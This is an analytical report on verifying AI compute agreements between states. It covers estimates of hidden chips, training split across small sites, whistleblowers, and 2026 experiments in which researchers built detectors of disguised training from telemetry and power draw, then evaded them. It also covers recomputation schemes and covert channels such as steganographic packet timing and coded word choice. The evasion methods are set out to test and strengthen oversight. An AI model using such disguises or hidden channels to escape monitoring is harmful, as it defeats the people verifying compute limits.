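Some estimates of total chip production depend on the data centres that the verifier is trying to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two Amazon sites contained 1.3 million of the company's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those installed. If the true share were 40 per cent, the total would be 3.25 million chips, but at 60 per cent it would be about 2.2 million, over a million fewer. If a verifier inferred the total from known sites and then subtracted those sites, the remainder would mostly reflect its guess about their share. The verifier needs production figures from the factories, which inspectors would have to check.

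#### Sampling from a register

A complete register of chips would make the problem much easier. Suppose it listed all 1.86 million chips, and China had moved 10,000 of them to the hidden site. An inspector who asked to see 560 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The operator might leave dummy servers in the racks, so the inspector would have to test each sampled chip with a cryptographic challenge.

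The operator could still say that a missing chip had broken. If 1 per cent of chips failed each year (another invented figure), 18,600 would leave the register annually, nearly twice as many as the cluster needs. Inspectors should therefore watch chips being destroyed, which they could not do with Iraq's missiles. Sampling also cannot detect chips that were never registered. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be unregistered, so the agreement could offer an amnesty to owners who declared them before it took effect.

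### How much a state could hide, and for how long

The most developed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project also estimates that a state that hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them for dangerous military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

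The method relies on the size of large data centres and on manufacturers' customer records. Smuggled chips are a serious problem for it because the records do not show where they went. If China has 1.86 million chips, including 660,000 smuggled ones, the project's figure of 1.5 per cent is about 28,000 chips. Even if every other chip were accounted for, inspectors would have to find 96 per cent of the smuggled ones to leave only that many undetected.

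The estimate of more than a decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The main danger in the scenario is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, Larsen (2026) estimates that this would happen six times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would take about 26 years to do the research that one with the other 98.5 per cent could do in a year, or between 10 and 44 years across Larsen's range.

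The same 28,000 chips could reach the 10²⁵ limit in about ten days, or some 35 times a year. The hidden share might therefore be acceptable if the agreement aims to prevent one country from gaining a decisive lead, but not if a single run above the limit could produce a dangerous model.

Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A hidden project could avoid some of its own research, and so move faster, by stealing the weights of a leading model or by using distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both among the open problems. Over time, better algorithms would also let the project train a more capable model on the same chips. Astral Codex Ten notes that if academic computers could one day train a dangerous AI, an agreement that does not rely on trust would become impossible.

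### Training spread over many small sites

An operator could split the 10,000 chips among several buildings. In most large training runs, chips exchange data at every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each site sends two bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes. Sending this every ten seconds would require 160 gigabits a second, but sending it once an hour would require less than half a gigabit a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reports that the company Prime Intellect used an open-source version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters. It also describes an improvement that sends the parameters in portions, which lowers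 the peaks in network traffic, so a verifier watching for regular bursts of data would have less to detect.

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Small sites are also common in legitimate plans. In the Chinese projects that Tom's Hardware describes, one site was to have 70 per cent of the chips, and the other 38 would have an average of about 900 each. A site with 900 chips needs just over a megawatt for its computing equipment.

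Splitting the cluster into smaller sites gives inspectors more places to find, so it helps the operator only if the number of similar-looking buildings grows faster than the number of hidden sites. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 suspicious buildings and the verifier visits 40 of them at random each year. It has a 4 per cent chance of finding a single hidden site but a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20. If dividing the cluster by 20 also raises the number of suspicious buildings to 20,000, the chance falls back to about 4 per cent. Each extra site also needs staff, equipment and a cover story, and one discovery might lead inspectors to the rest through purchase records or network connections.

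A rule that exempts small owners would make it easier to split a cluster among front companies. If anyone could own 100 chips without declaring them, 100 front companies could legally own 10,000 undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds below the size of violation that worries the verifier, so that several smaller violations do not add up to one of that size. For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting network connections. For example, groups of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only slow links to the outside, enough to send a chatbot's replies but not the data needed for training.

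### Insiders

Someone who works in a building knows whether its servers are real. A hidden cluster also needs people outside the laboratory, including builders, electricians, chip suppliers and accountants. Published contributor lists for three well-known AI models range from 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues.

If each of N insiders has an independent chance p of reporting the violation, the chance that at least one does is

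1 − (1 − p)^N

If 300 insiders each have an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing an undeclared data centre, the chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent. With 30 insiders, it is 26 per cent. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the group small and to choose people who are loyal or afraid. It can also divide the work so that few of them know what it is for. As AI systems take over more engineering, fewer people will need to know.

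An insider also needs a safe way to report. Encrypted messages do not help someone whose computer and office are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could identify an informant from a longer visit. The employees could use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Even employees who did not know about a violation could help, because an engineer may notice that a declared job never ran.

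The operator might send impostors to interviews, or leave out the people who know most. Verifiers could check employees' publications and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. Each additional impostor is also another person who might reveal the deception. Staff who work only at a secret site are a harder problem because verifiers may not know they exist.

Rewards can persuade more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers shared $83 million in awards for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. Because people who inform on a government risk more than their jobs, an AI agreement might also have to offer them asylum.

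Rewards for informants also attract false reports, and an operator could plant some itself. A planted informant might name an empty warehouse and use up a visit. Ten such reports would use up a quarter of the year's quota of visits. After several false reports, the verifier might dismiss a true one, as American analysts did before the Cuban missile crisis. An operator could also mislead the verifier through an honest employee, such as a guard who reports that a warehouse is full of AI servers, unaware that the boxes contain replicas.

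Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently. The verifier should also ask for details that someone making up a report would struggle to supply, such as serial numbers or the name of the company that installed the cooling equipment, and check them before using a visit. A planted informant can pass these tests by giving true information, but the operator then has to reveal a real secret. The verifier should keep some visits for sites it chooses at random, so that false reports can never use up the whole quota.

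## Disguised training: the 2026 experiments on chip telemetry and power draw

A verifier that has found every data centre still has to work out whether the chips inside are secretly being used for training. In 2026 several researchers built detectors for training disguised as permitted work, then tried to fool those detectors. Some detectors read the chip's telemetry, and others measure its power draw.

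### Reading the chip's own sensors

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used only readings that Nvidia chips already report. It recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting these signals does not slow the chip, and they do not reveal the model or its training data. An earlier method that read more detailed counters added at least 1,200 per cent to a job's running time.

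The two researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of those as something else. Another 352 runs were inference. In the remaining 185, the chips either did other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, or sat idle.

The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It computes 166 statistics from 30 seconds of readings, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. It uses these to classify whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. It was 98.2 per cent accurate, catching 98.9 per cent of the training samples and raising a false alarm on 3.06 per cent of the others. The detector was trained on other runs of the same kinds, including disguised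 ones, so these figures describe its performance on familiar work.

The detector also transferred well to new hardware. When trained without data from one chip model, it still classified undisguised workloads on that model with more than 99 per cent accuracy. It needed varied training examples to do this. Detectors trained on a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

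A simpler rule that looked only for training's characteristic ratio of calculation to memory traffic would have failed, because 101 of the 286 non-training jobs the researchers tried had that ratio too. The detector has to follow how the readings change over time.

### Five rounds of attacker against detector

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on the results. They ended with 20 families of disguise. The ranges in this table run from the most to the least successful disguise in each round.

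| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection rate before retraining | Detection rate after retraining on other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
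| 4, several chips | Shifting work among chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with access to the detector's inner workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The detector caught every disguise once it had seen examples of it. The right-hand column better indicates how it would perform against an operator that invents a new disguise. Outside the fifth round, the detector caught an average of 95.2 per cent of disguises that used a method it had not seen before. The 43 per cent is its result on one family from the fifth round, which hid a light form of training among inference.

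The results for machines with several chips are the most encouraging, because large models need thousands of chips working together, and those chips exchange data in patterns that are hard to conceal. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, and links between machines behave differently from links inside one. The researchers also designed the four multi-chip disguises before the round in which the attacker could study the detector's inner workings.

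A cheap household smart plug provided a useful check by measuring the power the researchers' desktop computer drew from the wall. They compared this with the chip's reported power on 49 jobs. For ordinary jobs, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Some disguises kept the main processor so busy that this rose to 180 to 230 watts. The plug measured the extra power, which the chip's telemetry did not include.

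### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason why training should be hard to disguise. Inference takes one forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the model's weights and takes about twice as much calculation. Training on a token (a word or part of one) therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. The researchers argue that an operator can move this energy use around or reduce it by training less, but cannot otherwise avoid it.

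The argument helps a verifier only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed. If inference uses energy e per token, a chip that serves I tokens and trains on T tokens uses

E = e × (I + 3T)

Suppose the operator declares that it served 1 million tokens but actually served 700,000 and trained on 100,000. The total energy is the same, so the verifier would have to find out that 300,000 of the declared tokens were never served. It cannot learn this from the operator's own count, so it needs independent evidence, such as recomputation of the declared work or a measure of the traffic leaving the building.

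The energy a calculation uses also varies. It depends on the number format, the data, the clock speed and where in memory the data sits, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured energy use on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. The most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. A meter measures only the total, so a few energy-intensive operations can give the same reading as many that use less energy.

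They worked out how much hidden work a power reading could fail to exclude, even from a perfect meter and with the number format of the declared work already checked:

hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its cost + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The energy used by each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation may use as little as 0.51. The uncertainty in declared work could therefore conceal work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 90 per cent of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty in idle power could conceal another 26 per cent. The total of 116 per cent exceeds 100 per cent because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the chip can run simpler formats faster.

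This ceiling is pessimistic, because it assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once and that hidden operations use as little energy as ones that compute nothing useful. But Kimpson and colleagues also made pairs of honest and dishonest runs that used the same energy, and the dishonest ones hid up to 41 per cent of a chip's capacity. The true limit lies between 41 per cent and the ceiling.

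Recomputation lowers the ceiling on hidden work to 34 per cent if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, which no verifier can yet observe reliably. The ceiling falls to 5.9 per cent if hidden work uses as much power as the two samples of real AI computation measured in the experiments, and the verifier can rule out the lowest idle power readings. Even 5.9 per cent could matter at a large site. Nobody has shown that the figure holds for 10,000 chips like the H100, but if it did, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

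### Measuring the current from outside

An operator that controls a chip's software can invent telemetry readings or replay those from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that the verifier would own. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the changing current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data.

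They then recorded four kinds of disguise. A detector trained on any three of them caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, with one exception. It caught light training mixed with inference, which had also troubled Rahman and Tajdari's detector, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the moment when a model updates its weights raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The researchers added the rule after seeing the disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the detector would catch a new one. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

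Metering a building's power supply would be much simpler than putting a probe on every chip, although the meter would mix the signals of many jobs. Chips that train together calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

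The researchers tried eight disguises, and only one worked, and only in its most extreme forms. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way. If each of the day's 288 five-minute periods had given an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, almost no run would have escaped. But the daily test used a stricter threshold, and a disguise that works for five minutes probably tends to go on working.

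We don't know whether the method would work on a real building, because all of this data came from a model of a data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would trigger the detector. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand, which grid operators want for their own reasons, could weaken or remove the rhythm.

### A monitor that knows only permitted work

These detectors all look for activity that resembles training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector using only examples of permitted work, and it flags everything else. The verifier needs no examples of cheating, and a disguise has to match the declared work, not just look unlike training.

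Kimpson clamped a coil to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The detector scores each five seconds of current for how unusual it is, and an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive scores are above a threshold. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods of text generation. The detector flagged all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the other 141 triggered a new one.

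The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and the test included less than half an hour of text generation.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The alarm was on more than 99 per cent of the time when the chip ran ordinary non-AI jobs. An agreement would therefore have to require operators to declare everything they run.

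### Loud failures and silent ones

The monitor recognises permitted work by using reference recordings made on the operator's own chip. Kimpson split these recordings into two sets, trained the detector on one, and used the other to fix the alarm threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of the samples in that set exceeded.

An incomplete reference can cause obvious failures. When both sets contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspectors can tell that something is wrong and record the missing work.

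The same omission can also make the monitor fail silently. Kimpson left idle time out of the learning set but kept it in the threshold set. The detector therefore treated idle current as anomalous, which raised the threshold so far that hidden training also fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. Careless inspectors could make this mistake without the operator's help.

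An operator that secretly trains a model while inspectors record the reference can deliberately cause a silent failure. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work in the threshold set was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden training run. Including training in the learning set also made later training look normal. In each case the monitor raised fewer false alarms, so inspectors who judged it by that measure would have thought it had improved.

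Inspectors can look for a silent failure by running a known training job and checking that the monitor reacts. After the careless omission, the monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of known training, whereas a working monitor flagged 100 per cent. The check is less useful against deliberate corruption. After the 18 samples raised the threshold, the monitor missed the disguised run but still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training. The test job therefore has to resemble the cheating that inspectors fear, which means they again have to imagine disguises in advance.

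Kimpson compares the reference recording to the reference warhead in a template check, where the hard part is establishing that the original is genuine. Inspectors would have to control the chip while recording, so that the operator could not run anything else on it. They would also have to record on several days, because a reference from a few minutes of one session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

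Detectors that learn from examples of training can also fail on unfamiliar permitted work. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on the new recordings. The version that had learned about disguises caught all three runs in which training ran alongside inference, but it also flagged every sample of prompt reading. The other version flagged only 2.4 per cent of prompt reading but completely missed the best-hidden run. A verifier could not have predicted these outcomes by examining either version.

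### From one chip to 100,000

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the detector flags 989 of the 1,000 training chips and 3,029 of the other 99,000, so only about a quarter of the alarms are true. If a disguise cuts the detection rate to 43 per cent, only 12 per cent of the alarms are true. This is the base-rate problem from inspection games, and it recurs with every 30-second sample.

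A verifier can improve these odds by judging groups of chips together. If errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 31 of 1,000 chips running one permitted job, and almost never more than 60. At the 43 per cent rate, it would flag about 430 of 1,000 chips running a disguised training job. An alarm set at 100 flagged chips would separate the two. But errors on chips running the same job are unlikely to be independent, so the verifier might flag the whole group for an unusual permitted job or miss the whole group when training is well disguised.

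If each of a site's 100,000 chips produced false alarms at Kimpson's much lower rate of one in 8.8 hours, the site would have about 11,000 an hour, or more than 270,000 a day.

One alarm is also a very weak basis for an estimate. If false alarms arrive at random, one in 8.8 hours gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours, or between 300 and 63,000 an hour across the whole site. Even this range mostly describes idle chips. Kimpson's text-generation data contain no alarms but cover less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out six an hour on every busy chip.

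If a verifier could handle 100 alarms a day from this site, each chip could average no more than one every 1,000 days. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 chip-days of varied permitted work without a false alarm. A hundred chips could complete that in a month, so an operator and a verifier could run the test together before an agreement took effect.

### An operator that knows the detector

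Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario for governance". They compare an attacker who has the detector's inner workings to a developer that has infiltrated the regulator and stolen its software. If that comparison is right, the results from the earlier rounds are the better basis for planning, and the fifth shows how bad things could get.

Between rival states, however, the fifth round looks more like the normal case. A government is unlikely to let a rival install a device in its data centres without examining the design, because the device might be used for spying. The inspectors would also want to show others how they reached an accusation. Both needs make the detector hard to keep secret. In their simulations of building power, Kimpson and colleagues assumed from the start that the operator knew the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification.

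On this view, even the detection rates of 43 to 87 per cent are too favourable. The attacker in the fifth round had studied the fourth-round detector, but the researchers then retrained the detector on other disguises before measuring those rates. An operator that can inspect the current detector can design its disguise after the last retraining, so the comparable result is the one from before the researchers retrained, when the fourth-round detector caught as few as 6 per cent.

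Which side of the dispute is right may depend largely on who the parties are. A cloud company that checks its customers can keep its detector secret and change it every week, so Rahman and Tajdari's description fits that case well. Two governments cannot easily do the same. They could publish the detector and keep secret only when and where it takes samples, but this would do little to expose a disguise that runs all the time.

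Evading a published detector can still take much more compute. The one disguise that beat the simulated building meter required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a small model to the same standard. With that much extra compute, the 29-day run on 10,000 chips discussed earlier would take 56 to 106 days. Rahman and Tajdari expect such increases to make evasion uneconomic for the largest models. A company might well give up, but a government that wanted the model for military reasons could accept the expense. Even then, the verifier would have several more weeks to notice the run.

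### Conditions for trusting telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the sensor readings are true. If the attacker only rents the chips, the cloud company can read the sensors itself. An operator that owns the chips could make them report anything, so the researchers set three conditions for trusting the readings it provides.

The monitoring program must read the sensors by a route that the operator's software cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings, together with a fresh random number from the verifier, before they leave it, so that nobody can substitute readings from another chip or an earlier day. The verifier must also be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the agreed version, since otherwise the operator could install one that labels everything as inference.

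Current chips do not meet these conditions. An Nvidia chip can prove its identity with built-in keys, but these do not show that the power figure it reports is correct. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. They also doubt that protected areas inside processors would solve the problem, because researchers have repeatedly broken into those areas.

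They therefore asked what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the chip nor the computer around it. The verifier sends the chip a calculation it cannot prepare for and measures how long the correct answer takes. A chip busy with other work takes longer to return it. In their tests on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre chip, answers slowed when a language model was running at the same time, and slowed more with a larger model.

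In another of their tests, the verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, fetching it back causes a delay. A verifier could use this test to keep enough memory filled on a chip declared idle to prevent it from training a large model.

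These tests can detect whether a chip is occupied, but not whether it is training a model or running inference. Some also use a lot of power, because the chip has to keep solving puzzles. Another chip of the same model elsewhere could answer in place of the one under inspection, because the researchers can use rounding errors to identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

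### Splitting a run among cloud providers

A developer that rents chips can also avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run among several accounts or companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the amount the bank must report. They propose that cloud companies identify their customers and share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

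Their method flags a job as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a threshold. It then adds up the compute of a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run side by side and exchange a lot of data. Under a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the suggested threshold for a single job is 10²⁴ FLOP. A run divided into 50 jobs of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would trigger an inspection once the total reached the limit.

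Seferis and Fist argue that masking cannot defeat this method, because a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the calculation that training requires. Their argument is stronger than one that relies on recognising a pattern, but the method produces many false alarms. For example, a chatbot service on a thousand chips would also pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because few companies can afford to train the largest models.

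The researchers did not test the method on real cloud records, and it depends on knowing who the customer is. Jobs run through substitute customers, like the one in the alleged Supermicro scheme, would be missing from the running total unless the cloud companies discovered the connection.

The one failure Seferis and Fist identify is training whose separate parts hardly communicate. They thought this unlikely for the largest models, because the published experiments were small and the remaining traffic would still be heavy and regular. Newer evidence casts some doubt on this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator from published results, including those from a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. The simulator predicts that a developer could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within two years using 34 sites, each with the computing power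 of at most 16 H100s, and about $31 million of hardware.

Those sites would need connections of only 100 megabits a second, which can carry about a terabyte a day. Cloud companies could still notice regular exchanges of that size if they looked for them. But Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, whereas sites this small could be almost anywhere. Rahman recommends requiring owners to register clusters above a set amount of chip memory as well as compute, because small sites struggle to hold a large model.

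## Checking declared work by recomputation

Power draw and telemetry give only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. A verifier can test the work more directly by having the operator declare each job and then rerunning some of them. If the declared model, given the declared input, does not produce the declared output, either the declaration is false or something has malfunctioned. The verifier needs records that the operator cannot rewrite, and it must check them without learning the operator's secrets or reading its customers' messages.

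Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do this between rival states in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the draft that applies the covert-adversary argument to AI. Simple devices record all the traffic in and out of a group of chips, and powerful computers later check a random sample of it. Cankaya aims for a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. The full system is still a design, though researchers have tried out some of its parts.

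### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Two rivals can hardly agree that a chip is free of tampering by either side. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

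Cankaya therefore lets each side bring its own computers, and the two sides jointly trust only parts simple enough for both to inspect. The most important is the fibre splitter, two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one continues down both. With a splitter on a cable, each side sees exactly what the other receives. Another part, the data diode, lets light travel in only one direction.

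### One request from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

1. The request enters a group of a few hundred chips through a cable, and the summary leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, sits on the cable. It receives a stream of bytes in which this request is mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance commands.
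2. The tap divides the stream into batches and computes a hash of each one. A hash is the fingerprint that serves as a commitment. The tap adds no time of its own, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier through a fibre with a splitter. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Both sides note when the hashes arrive.
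4. The operator keeps the traffic, or enough information to regenerate it. It also keeps a list that matches hashes to jobs, in which hashes 5,001 to 5,040, for example, are a reply from model A.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The operator supplies the original traffic, the model and its settings. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check that the traffic matches the hashes.
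7. Each set runs the model again on the customer's request and compares the result with the recorded summary. It also checks whether the agreement permits the model and the use.
8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as the hashes of any records that failed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The contract stays in the building. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator that cheats has to fake records well enough to pass checks that don't exist yet.

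Recomputation needs fast AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. In the sealed room, a small trusted computer gives the chip the contract and the model but withholds the operator's summary. A tampered chip cannot fake a match because it has no access to the answer it would have to produce.

The records could take up a lot of storage. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note that chatbots usually send each token of a reply separately, with about 200 bytes of formatting. If a company answers 17 billion requests a day with 500 tokens each, the formatting alone comes to 1.7 petabytes a day. Most of the formatting is predictable, so the operator could save space by storing the tokens and rebuilding the rest on demand.

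### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1 per cent of records false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent.

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
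| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

As with the dummy servers, the number of checks needed does not depend on the total, but 1 per cent of a larger total is more compute. In a fleet of 200,000 chips like the H100, 1 per cent is the work of 2,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. At 0.1 per cent, 200 chips would need almost five months to reach the same figure. The verifier of a large fleet should therefore plan for the right-hand column.

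A verifier can spread its checks over time. At 300 a day, it would check 4,500 records in 15 days and have a 99 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records.

The formula depends on the share of records that are false, but an operator could put all its cheating into a few large records. A single falsely described job might use 1 per cent of a site's compute but be one record in ten million. The verifier should therefore select records with probability proportional to the compute they represent. The formula also assumes that recomputation always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching one with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

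### Complete capture

The sample is useful only if the taps record everything that crosses the boundary. Someone could add a second cable, hide a radio transmitter or carry out a disk, so the design needs guards, cameras and wiring inspections. An operator can also hide messages in legitimate traffic, for instance in the timing of packets or in header fields that hold arbitrary numbers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose retimes the packets and overwrites those fields.

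Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically hold the remaining hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but cannot realistically eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, moving the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes, would take about 50 years. But the same channel could carry about 1.8 million words of plain text a day, so an operator could keep a forbidden model inside the building and still read its answers.

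### Reproducible results

Recomputation also requires that a job give the same result each time it runs. AI chips round their numbers, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

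The sealed room can reproduce the original rounding given the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly for a small open model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the order of the original additions in software, so the sealed room does not need identical chips.

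When recomputation can't reproduce results exactly, the verifier has to accept small differences, and an operator can hide deviations within that tolerance. It might run a version of the declared model that takes less compute, or choose among nearly equivalent words to send a coded message.

### A random choice that neither side controls

An operator that knew which records the verifier would pick could keep those accurate and falsify the rest. It must therefore hand over its hashes before the verifier chooses. The operator, in turn, worries that a verifier free to choose could target the records most likely to contain secrets.

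A coin-flip protocol deals with both concerns. Each side secretly picks a number and gives the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the result. Neither side can control the sum, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. Cankaya and colleagues use this method to generate the random numbers that overwrite packet headers, and the two sides could also use it to select records.

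### Work that nobody declares

A hidden training run may send nothing out of the building until it finishes, so the verifier has no false record to find. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap on the outside cables only stops the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work. A verifier needs other measures to detect the work itself.

#### Accounting for spare capacity

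Recomputation makes compute accounting more reliable because it shows how much calculation each declared job really needed. Suppose declared work accounts for 70 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 chips. The operator then has to explain the use of the other 30 per cent, equivalent to 3,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

An auditor hired by a company could make the same calculation from job logs, cloud invoices and electricity bills, but the company writes the logs. An auditor who does not rerun any of the jobs checks only whether the company's records agree with each other.

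Rounding errors provide some independent evidence of undeclared work. If an operator slips undeclared requests into the same batch as declared ones, the larger batch may change the rounding, so that a rerun with the declared batch size doesn't match the original output. This evidence is disappearing as developers write software that gives identical results whatever the batch size, as DeepSeek has done for its V4 model. Such software makes recomputation easier, but it also means that hidden requests don't affect the replies to declared ones.

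#### Memory checks

For chips that the operator declares idle, the verifier can use a version of Monfared and colleagues' test, which fills the memory with random data and times the answers to queries about that data. A server reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

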